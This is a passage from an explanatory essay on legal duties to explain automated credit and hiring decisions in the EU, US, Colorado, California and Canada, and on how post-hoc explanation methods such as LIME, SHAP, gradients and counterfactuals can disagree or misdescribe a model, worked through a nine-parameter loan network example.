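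### What lenders owe under consumer credit law

Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), lets consumers request human intervention from the lender whenever an assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. This intervention consists of a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision; a chance for the consumer to give their own view; and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

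"Involves" sets a much lower threshold than "solely" in Article 22. If a loan officer considers the score but makes up their own mind, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but the directive still applies. The directive also always places the duty on the lender, so nobody has to work out whether the bank drew strongly on an outside score. However, the lender may not know how the score was calculated. The GDPR, as interpreted in SCHUFA, avoids this problem by putting the duty on the credit agency, because the agency knows the method. Under the directive, a bank that buys scores will need a contract that obliges the agency to supply an explanation the bank can pass on.

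The directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Unlike the GDPR, it takes effect through national laws, so a consumer whose country has not passed one generally cannot rely on the directive against a private bank. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, which have their own directive. It would not have helped CK, because a monthly subscription to a phone service does not count as credit.

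Both laws apply when a machine processes somebody's data, whether or not anyone understands the machine. A points table that a clerk could apply by hand triggers the same duties as a neural network once a computer applies it, so these rights cover the old, convoluted benefits software as well as modern models.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does depend on the technology, but it regulates systems by their use more than by their opacity. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, access to public benefits and evaluating people's creditworthiness. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes the creditworthiness entry for its members in the leasing business. The duties for a high-risk system are the same whether it is easy or impossible to interpret.

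Article 13 obliges developers to design such systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known limitations and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. That qualifier makes the duty rather soft, since a developer whose system has no such ability seems to have nothing to report. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, override it and stop the system. Neither article gives anything directly to the person affected by the decision.

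Article 86 of the EU AI Act, titled "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", applies when a deployer takes a decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human took the decision, as long as the output formed a basis for it. Systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure are exempt.

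An explanation of the system's role tells a rejected job applicant whether the software ranked all the candidates or merely checked their qualifications, but it doesn't obviously tell them why the software ranked them low. A court could read "the main elements of the decision" to include that reason, and one that followed *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* might well do so, but the phrase itself refers to the deployer's decision, not the model's calculation.

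Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. Now that the Court has found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, Article 86 adds little for solely automated decisions. In consumer lending, the credit directive covers most of the remaining decisions. Article 86 should matter most in fields such as hiring or university admissions, where a person considers a score when deciding and no sector-specific law requires an explanation.

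Before Article 86 applied, a district court in Sofia began asking the Court of Justice of the EU what the article means. In the Court of Justice's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a dispute over mobile phone bills, the Sofia court asked, among many other things, whether a judge may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm". The Court of Justice's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that in December 2025 it dismissed a second set of questions, from a case between the same parties, as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not sufficiently explained why it needed answers. Another of the Sofia court's references, which EU Law Radar discusses, concerns an expert witness who used software to prepare a report. The Sofia court wants to know whether the expert must account for every calculation, and whether questions may be raised about a law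 that does not yet apply.

### When Article 86 can be used

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. According to the amendment's preamble, the rules were postponed because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late.

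The amendment moved the application dates of Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2, and Article 26, which is in Section 3. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. The amendment does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article keeps the general date in Article 113, 2 August 2026. Several guides to the Act give this as the date when the right to an explanation begins.

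The right exists in law, but almost nobody can use it in practice yet. The postponement of Section 1 is a fair but not decisive argument for this. Article 86 covers high-risk systems, and Section 1 contains the article that classifies systems as high-risk. But Article 86 also refers directly to the list in Annex III, which a court could consult without the classification rule.

Article 111(2), as amended, is a more serious obstacle. It concerns high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the date when the Chapter III rules apply. For operators of those systems, including deployers, "this Regulation" applies only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date onwards. The provision covers the whole Act except its list of prohibited practices, so it covers Article 86. Any credit-scoring system that refuses someone today is already in service before the relevant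 date, 2 December 2027. On the plain wording, nobody can enforce Article 86 against a lender before then.

A refused applicant could reply that the exemption exists to spare developers a redesign, and that telling someone the reasons for a decision requires no redesign. The preamble partly supports this argument, since it explains the grace period mostly in terms of developers, certification and product design. But the article itself refers to "operators" and "this Regulation", and a court would have to read both terms more narrowly than they are written to accept the argument.

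The exemption also has no end date for private companies. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that a hiring system marketed before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely unless someone altered it substantially. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged. It is hard to say how much the word "significant" will limit the exemption. Lenders retrain their models regularly, and if retraining on new data counts as a change of design, most of them will soon lose the exemption.

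| Provision | Trigger | Who owes the duty | Content | Usable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation responsible for the processing, which can be a credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | The lender | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review | 20 November 2026, through national law |
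| AI Act, Article 13 | Supply of a high-risk system | The developer, towards the deployer | Instructions, including accuracy and limitations | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design of a high-risk system | Mainly the developer | Means for people to interpret, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision that rests on the output of an Annex III system and significantly affects someone | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in effect |

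### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed amending the GDPR, as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. One amendment would have changed Article 22 from a right not to face automated decisions into a list of cases in which organisations may make them. It would also have clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even where a human could have taken it. Businesses welcomed the certainty, but AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban to make such decisions easier.

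National governments resisted the change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to delegations on 20 February, and the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been removed. The Commission's wording could still return when the Council and the Parliament negotiate a final text. The AI amendment that became law in July was a separate bill and does not change the GDPR. The Article 22 that the Court interpreted stays in force unless both institutions adopt a new version.

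The proposal threatens the right to explanation less than some critics fear. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rests on Article 15(1)(h), and permitting more automated decisions would, if anything, increase the number that organisations have to explain.

### One refusal under the three laws

Suppose the lender with the nine-parameter network refuses a consumer loan in December 2026. The applicant has an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.6 on the network's scale, which gives a score of −0.8. The website sends the refusal without human involvement.

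Under the GDPR this is a clear case of an Article 22 decision, and the applicant can request an explanation. The lender normally has a month to reply. Sending the three formulas would not be enough because, although they are short, most applicants could not follow them. A counterfactual would seem better. The lender could explain that, with the same income, the network would have approved the loan at a debt of 0.34 or less, and that no change in income alone would have helped. This explanation is true and brief, and the applicant can act on it.

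A counterfactual can also mislead. Suppose the applicant pays the debt down to 0.34 and gets a raise that takes the income to 1.0. The score is now 0.3, and the lender refuses again. In this network a higher income can count against an applicant, and the counterfactual omitted this. The effect of income is arguably one of the "principles actually applied", so a strict court could require the lender to disclose it, but a lenient court could accept the counterfactual alone because the Court of Justice said that information of this type might suffice.

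The Consumer Credit Directive lets the same applicant dispute the decision with a person. The lender must explain the assessment, listen to the applicant's reply and review the decision. Running the network again will produce −0.8 again, so the review is useful only if the reviewer can consider other evidence, such as a debt the applicant has already repaid, and has the authority to depart from the score. The lender may still refuse the loan, because the directive creates no right to one.

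The AI Act does not yet help the applicant. The network is high-risk because it evaluates creditworthiness, but it entered service before December 2027. If the lender replaces it with a new system in 2028, Article 86 will apply in principle, but the other two laws will mostly take precedence. Article 13 might help the applicant more, because if the lender bought the new system, it would have the developer's instructions to use when writing its explanation.

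If a loan officer approves whatever the network recommends, the decision still counts as solely automated, because European data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. If the officer weighs the case and sometimes overrules the network, Article 22 does not apply, and the GDPR's duty to explain the logic probably does not either. The applicant would then depend on the credit directive for an explanation. That directive does not cover applications for a flat or a job, so similar human review in those cases could leave a refused applicant with no enforceable right to an explanation until the AI Act's provisions take effect.

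## Duties to give reasons in the United States and Canada

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but since 1976 lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. A lender that turns down an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice, which either states the reasons or explains how to get them. It must also send a notice if it closes someone's account, worsens the account's terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

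Congress added the notice to make discrimination harder. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, reviewed this history in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). In 1976 a Senate committee called the notice "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the Act's antidiscrimination purpose. Appeals court judges later reasoned that lenders who know they will have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The committee also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit and to catch decisions based on wrong information.

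These requirements apply whether or not the lender uses software. The notice must give the factors that a loan officer actually reviewed in deciding by judgment alone, or the factors that software actually scored.

### What the notice has to contain

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state its principal reasons specifically. Telling applicants that they fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It can give any number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even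 if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The rule is much less strict about how much the lender must explain. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The applicant can usually guess whether the value was too high or too low.

In the nine-parameter loan network, the refused applicant would probably guess wrong about how income affected the decision. The Bureau accepts a method of choosing reasons that compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the biggest shortfalls. Suppose those people have an average income of 0.65 and an average debt of 0.35, for a score of 0.6. The refused applicant, with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.6, scored −0.8. The formula 3 − x1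 − 5·x2 produces both scores, so debt accounts for 1.25 of the 1.4 gap and income for 0.15. A notice with two reasons would list debt first and income second. Both reasons are accurate, but nearly everyone would take "income" to mean that the income was too low, when in fact the applicant's higher income reduced the score. Regulation B does not require the lender to correct that impression.

The calculation is easy because one formula covers both cases. The Bureau's method assumes something like an old-fashioned points table, in which every factor has its own points. A large network has no such points, so the lender needs a separate technique to divide the score among the inputs. Regulation B allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but it is not obvious what a lender using a network should compare its results with.

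Lenders can use sample forms from an appendix to Regulation B, which list common reasons and leave a space for others. The forms are only illustrations, so if the real reason is not listed, the lender has to write it in. Ticking the nearest listed reason instead breaks the rule.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. This disclosure doesn't replace the adverse action notice, because an applicant who knows why a score was low may still not know why the lender refused. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers employers, landlords and insurers who use consumer reports, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only creditors.

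### The Bureau refuses the black-box excuse

In the 2022 circular, which mentioned "black-box" models by name, the Bureau concluded that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any. Lenders therefore may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and they cannot defend themselves by saying that they do not understand their own methods.

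The American rule on credit came close to the House of Lords committee's recommendation that nobody should deploy a system that cannot produce a full explanation of its decisions. It is easier to satisfy, though, because a lender needs to give only a few correctly chosen factors. A bank could therefore comply without understanding most of what its network does.

The lender would still have to know that the factors were the right ones. In a footnote, the Bureau warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, and that they may be unable to do so for less interpretable models. I think the footnote was the most demanding part of the circular, because a lender that took it seriously might have had to replace its model, while it could comply with the rest by improving its paperwork.

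The CFPB's second circular, released in September 2023 and printed in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), dealt with the sample forms. If an algorithm leads a lender to refuse someone because of their profession, the Bureau wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague. The Bureau cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines because of purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

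Having to be this specific might lead a lender to drop a variable altogether, because few banks would want to tell customers that they lost credit for visiting a pawn shop. The notice should discourage discrimination in the same way. But neither circular offers evidence of how often lenders respond like this.

### What survived the withdrawal

On 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, and CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among them. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which supports lawyers who represent consumers, points out that the Bureau did not criticise the content of any particular document. The Bureau objected to guidance in general and now wanted to issue it only where doing so would reduce the burden on firms. The withdrawal may not be final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements,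 and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

The circulars never bound lenders. The Bureau described them as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outsiders. The Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation do bind lenders, and withdrawing the circulars changed none of them. The interpretation still requires accurate reasons and has no exception for complicated models, so a lender that argues in court that its model is too complex to explain should still lose.

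The practical loss is probably in enforcement. The Bureau announced that it was reducing its own enforcement and leaving more to others. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that refused applicants can sue lenders themselves, but a person who receives a plausible false reason has little cause to do so. A government examiner can ask to see the model before anyone sues. The warning about unverified approximations is also gone, and Regulation B has no equally direct statement to replace it.

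The Bureau then changed Regulation B itself, though not the notice requirement. In April 2026 it removed the "effects test", which dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group more than others, even unintentionally. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 21 July and that the parties will file arguments into January 2027.

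This matters for neural networks because a network can learn to disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, as Amazon's résumé screener did. An adverse action notice lists only the factors in one person's decision. Somebody has to compare many decisions to find the pattern, and the effects test gave lenders a strong reason to do so. Without the test, preventing discrimination depends more on the notice, which isn't well suited to revealing statistical patterns.

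### Colorado gives up on impact assessments

Duties to explain decisions outside credit have mostly come from the states. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to manage risks, carry out impact assessments, and disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision after making it.

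The law never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis was worried about its complexity when he signed it, that industry objected, and that Elon Musk's xAI sued. In May 2026 legislators replaced the law with SB 26-189, which passed the state Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

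Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits, but exempts many insurers and health-care providers. It excludes some listed technologies but otherwise applies whether or not the technology uses a neural network or any other form of AI. Deployers must tell people that they use such technology, which they can do through a prominent public notice. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must describe in plain language, within 30 days, the decision and "the role the covered ADMT [automated decision-making technology] played in the consequential decision".

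Describing the "role" of software in a decision explains much less than giving a reason for the decision. An employer might write that it rejected an applicant after software ranked the applications and placed this one in the bottom half. The applicant still wouldn't know what lowered the ranking. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also uses the word "role", but it requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision as well, which gives a court more to examine.

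The applicant can request the system's name, version and developer, and the categories and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied them. The applicant can also correct inaccurate data, but not a score or a prediction. A deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant that it is doing so.

Colorado kept a demand for reasons, but applied it within the firm. A person who is refused can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind that output. A deployer with an opaque network must therefore obtain those factors, but need not pass them on to the person who asked for the review.

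This review is the part of the new law most likely to change a decision, while the notices mainly affect paperwork. The 2024 law it replaced would have required firms to examine their systems for discrimination even if nobody complained. Under the new law, pressure to fix a model comes mostly from the state's existing discrimination law, which also applies to automated decisions. A court can divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

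Lenders can use their federal notice in Colorado if it also meets the state's requirements. They may need to add a few lines about the software and the applicant's rights. A refused borrower in Colorado will then learn both the principal reasons for the refusal and the software's role in it, while a rejected job applicant may learn only the software's role.

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what these disclosures should contain, which may include standards for describing the software's role. The rules could make the duty considerably stronger or require almost nothing. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 firms will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

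The xAI case may delay even that. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May 2026 that the federal court had barred the attorney general from enforcing either the old law or its replacement for anything that happens until 14 days after it rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI had signalled that it would file a new request, due by 11 June. If the bar is still in place on 1 January, the new duties will take effect, but nobody will be able to enforce them.

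### California and Canada

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy law, also begin on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules cover a decision only if the technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and they leave out insurance and public benefits. People can opt out of the automated decision, unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer. They can also ask for information about the technology's logic and how the business used the output in their case. This right to information is closer to European law than anything in Colorado's statute.

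A Californian firm can avoid these duties by involving a person in each decision. Under these rules, it then doesn't have to explain the model's logic, even if the model is unchanged. Involving a person may improve the decisions if that person has the time and authority to disagree with the software.

Canada's federal financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23, on managing the risks of models, in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and requires institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate how risky each one is, have it reviewed independently and monitor it in use. The guideline covers the whole risk that a model is wrong or that people misuse it, and explaining the model's outputs is only part of managing that risk. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen,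 2026) slightly overstated the requirement in July by describing banks and insurers as having under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

The guideline creates a lot of paperwork, but it is more likely than a customer notice to change the model, because a bank that cannot justify a high-risk network to its supervisor may have to restrict or simplify it. The supervisor can examine thousands of decisions, which no applicant can do. Refused applicants do not benefit directly, because the guideline does not require banks to give customers reasons.

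Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required businesses that make a fully automated decision about someone to tell that person, on request, the reasons and the principal factors and parameters behind it. They must also let the person present their case to an employee who can review the decision. The law clearly covers provincially regulated lenders, such as credit unions. Its application to federally regulated banks is less certain, so banks, which must justify their models to the federal supervisor, may not owe their customers an explanation.

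## How explanations are computed and when they misdescribe the model

Laws that require lenders to give reasons mostly don't specify how to compute them. For a large network, the usual choice is a post-hoc explanation.

The nine-parameter loan network is useful for trying these procedures because its whole rule is known, so anyone can check an explanation against it. The refused applicant again has an income of 0.8, a debt of 0.6 and a score of −0.8. Approval requires a score of 0.5.

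### LIME fits a straight line

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the fact that a complicated function often looks simple from close up. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the real applicant. Then it fits a simple formula g to the results, normally a weighted sum of a few inputs, by minimising

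Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model and z runs over the altered copies. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the applicant and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which in practice caps the number of inputs in the formula g. The coefficients in g form a feature attribution, a set of numbers giving each input's share in the output. LIME doesn't use the model's parameters, so it works on any model that people can run.

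LIME matches the network exactly around the refused applicant if the neighbourhood is small. Within about 0.14 of that applicant, the network's score is exactly 3 − x1 − 5·x2, so LIME gives weights of −1 for income and −5 for debt. If the neighbourhood is so wide that every possible applicant counts equally, the weights become −0.5 and −2.5, and the fitted formula puts the applicant's score at −0.57. Someone has to choose the neighbourhood's width, σ, and no single value suits every model.

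A small neighbourhood doesn't always help, either. The approved applicant with an income of 0.65 and a debt of 0.35 is exactly at a point where the slope of the network's score changes. The score falls at a rate of 2 if the applicant earns a little less, and at a rate of 1 if they earn a little more. LIME averages the two slopes, +2 and −1, and gives income a weight of +0.5, however small the neighbourhood. The applicant would conclude that a raise improves the score, when any raise would lower it.

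Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case in question, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind, and they suggested reporting how well the formula fits. The sampling adds another source of error, because a different random set of copies can produce a different formula. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this problem.

LIME can still find serious faults, even though its approximation of a model is rough. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. The explanations showed that the program relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

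### Shapley values share out the score

The most popular alternative comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to models under the name SHAP. The inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the score of some baseline. For M inputs, the share of input i is

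φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The formula switches the inputs from baseline to real values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages each input's changes over every order.

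With two inputs there are only two orders, so the calculation fits in a small table. It uses two baselines, one with no income or debt and one in the middle of both scales.

| Score with | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs at baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Only income at the applicant's value | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Only debt at the applicant's value | 0 | −0.3 |
| Both at the applicant's values | −0.8 | −0.8 |

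With (0, 0) as the baseline, switching income before debt changes the score by 1.6, and switching it after debt changes the score by −0.8. Income's share is the average, +0.4. Debt's share is −1.2, and the two shares add up to the total change of −0.8. With (0.5, 0.5) as the baseline, switching income changes the score by −0.3 or −0.5, depending on the order, so income's share is −0.4, and debt's is also −0.4. Income therefore appears to have helped this applicant under the first baseline but hurt them under the second. Both baselines have a score of 0, so we can't use their scores to choose between them.

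Supporters of SHAP often cite Lundberg and Lee's theorem that only Shapley values have three reasonable properties. The shares add up to the score being explained, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes somebody has already chosen v, and that this choice matters. Both calculations above satisfy the theorem.

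According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the reference is typically the model's average output or its output for a baseline chosen to suit the subject, such as an empty string for a text model. A lender might reasonably use applicants who were only just approved. With a baseline income of 0.65 and debt of 0.35, the shares are −0.15 for income and −1.25 for debt, the same figures that the US method for choosing the reasons in an adverse action notice gives. Choosing a baseline means deciding whom to compare the applicant with, and a refused applicant probably cares most about the people who got the loan. A lender's explanation is incomplete if it reports Shapley values without naming the baseline.

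### Slopes and saliency maps

Methods with access to the network's parameters can calculate the slope directly. The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each input changes, and for the refused applicant it is (−1, −5). In an image, each pixel is an input, and software can colour the pixels by the size of their gradients to produce a saliency map. In medicine, a saliency map might highlight the part of a scan that most affected a diagnosis.

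Gradients of image networks tend to look noisy, so researchers developed several variants. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the input's value, which gives −0.8 for income and −3.0 for debt. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline b to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

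On the path from (0, 0) to the applicant, income has a slope of 2 for the first 71% of the way and −1 after that, so its attribution is +0.91. Debt's attribution is −1.71. These also add up to −0.8, but they differ from the Shapley values for the same baseline because the inputs change together instead of one at a time.

### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by describing a change that would have altered it. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that the loan was refused because their income was £30,000 and that an income of £45,000 would have secured it, without disclosing how the model works. Ideally, the explanation describes the "closest possible world", in which the smallest possible change alters the decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt also argued that year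 that the GDPR contains no right to explanation.

The refused applicant's earlier counterfactual, a cut in debt from 0.6 to 0.34, changed only one input. If both inputs can change, the closest counterfactual depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the changes, the debt-only counterfactual is closest. If it is straight-line distance, an income of 0.75 and a debt of 0.35 is slightly closer, at 0.255 compared with 0.26 for the debt-only change. The lender could then truthfully tell the applicant that somebody who earned less and owed less would have got the loan. This is odd advice, but the applicant could learn from it that the network penalises income, which the debt-only counterfactual does not show.

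Wachter and colleagues knew that the nearest alternative is not always the most helpful, so they recommended giving people several, chosen partly by what the person can change. A lender who follows this recommendation has to decide which facts about a person are changeable, because the mathematics does not determine that.

Counterfactuals have one clear advantage over attributions: anybody who can run the model can check one by running it once. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that people who challenge a LIME or SHAP explanation are challenging an approximation that a different system built, not the model itself. This objection is fair for LIME but weaker for exact Shapley values, which are computed from the model's own scores, and it hardly applies to a counterfactual that somebody has tested.

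### One refusal, several correct accounts

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or LIME in a small neighbourhood | −1 per unit | −5 per unit |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0.5, 0.5) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0.65, 0.35) | −0.15 | −1.25 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | +0.91 | −1.71 |
| Counterfactual, debt only | No change | Cut to 0.34 |
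| Counterfactual, shortest straight line | Cut to 0.75 | Cut to 0.35 |

Every row is correct, but a lender could write different letters from them. If it used the second row, it would blame debt alone and might add that the applicant's income counted in their favour. If it used the third, it would blame income and debt equally. The sixth row gives the applicant a target, unlike the first. A lender that wanted to avoid awkward questions about income could, without lying, pick a method that left income out.

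Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Nearly all used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

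Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is a feature. They disagreed no more, and sometimes less, about logistic regression than about a neural network. On images, however, LIME and SHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

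They suggested that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods make different errors. That probably explains part of the disagreement, but the loan network shows that methods can disagree even when none of them is in error. In their data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, and the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how fast the score would change, while the second multiplies slopes by the size of an input or its distance from a baseline, so more accurate methods would still measure different things.

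*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give similar explanations of them, which lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree. This could help a lender that has to pick one explanation, but two similar explanations can both be misleading.

### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

For most networks nobody knows the right explanation, so researchers have looked for tests that a wrong one should fail. The best known is in Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and produced a saliency map at each stage. Randomizing the parameters erases what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change.

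Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, produced the same maps however much of the network the researchers scrambled. The maps changed for plain gradients and for Grad-CAM, a coarser method that uses the network's last image-processing layer. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, a bird was still recognizable in the map after several stages of scrambling. But when the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the map stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the scrambling began. Multiplying by the input largely explains why the bird's outline survives, because a black pixel with a value of zero gets zero in the map whatever the network's parameters are.

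In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. The researchers also found that an edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines without using a network, produced images much like some saliency maps. A doctor who trusts a map because it outlines the right organ may therefore be relying on edges in the image rather than on anything the network learned.

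*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the task. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and the maps differed visibly from those of a random network. So guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the model, and the tests do not establish that plain gradients are better. The original failure still matters to anyone using a map to check whether a network has learned something sensible, because on ordinary photographs the map looked the same when the network had learned nothing.

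### Hiding a biased model

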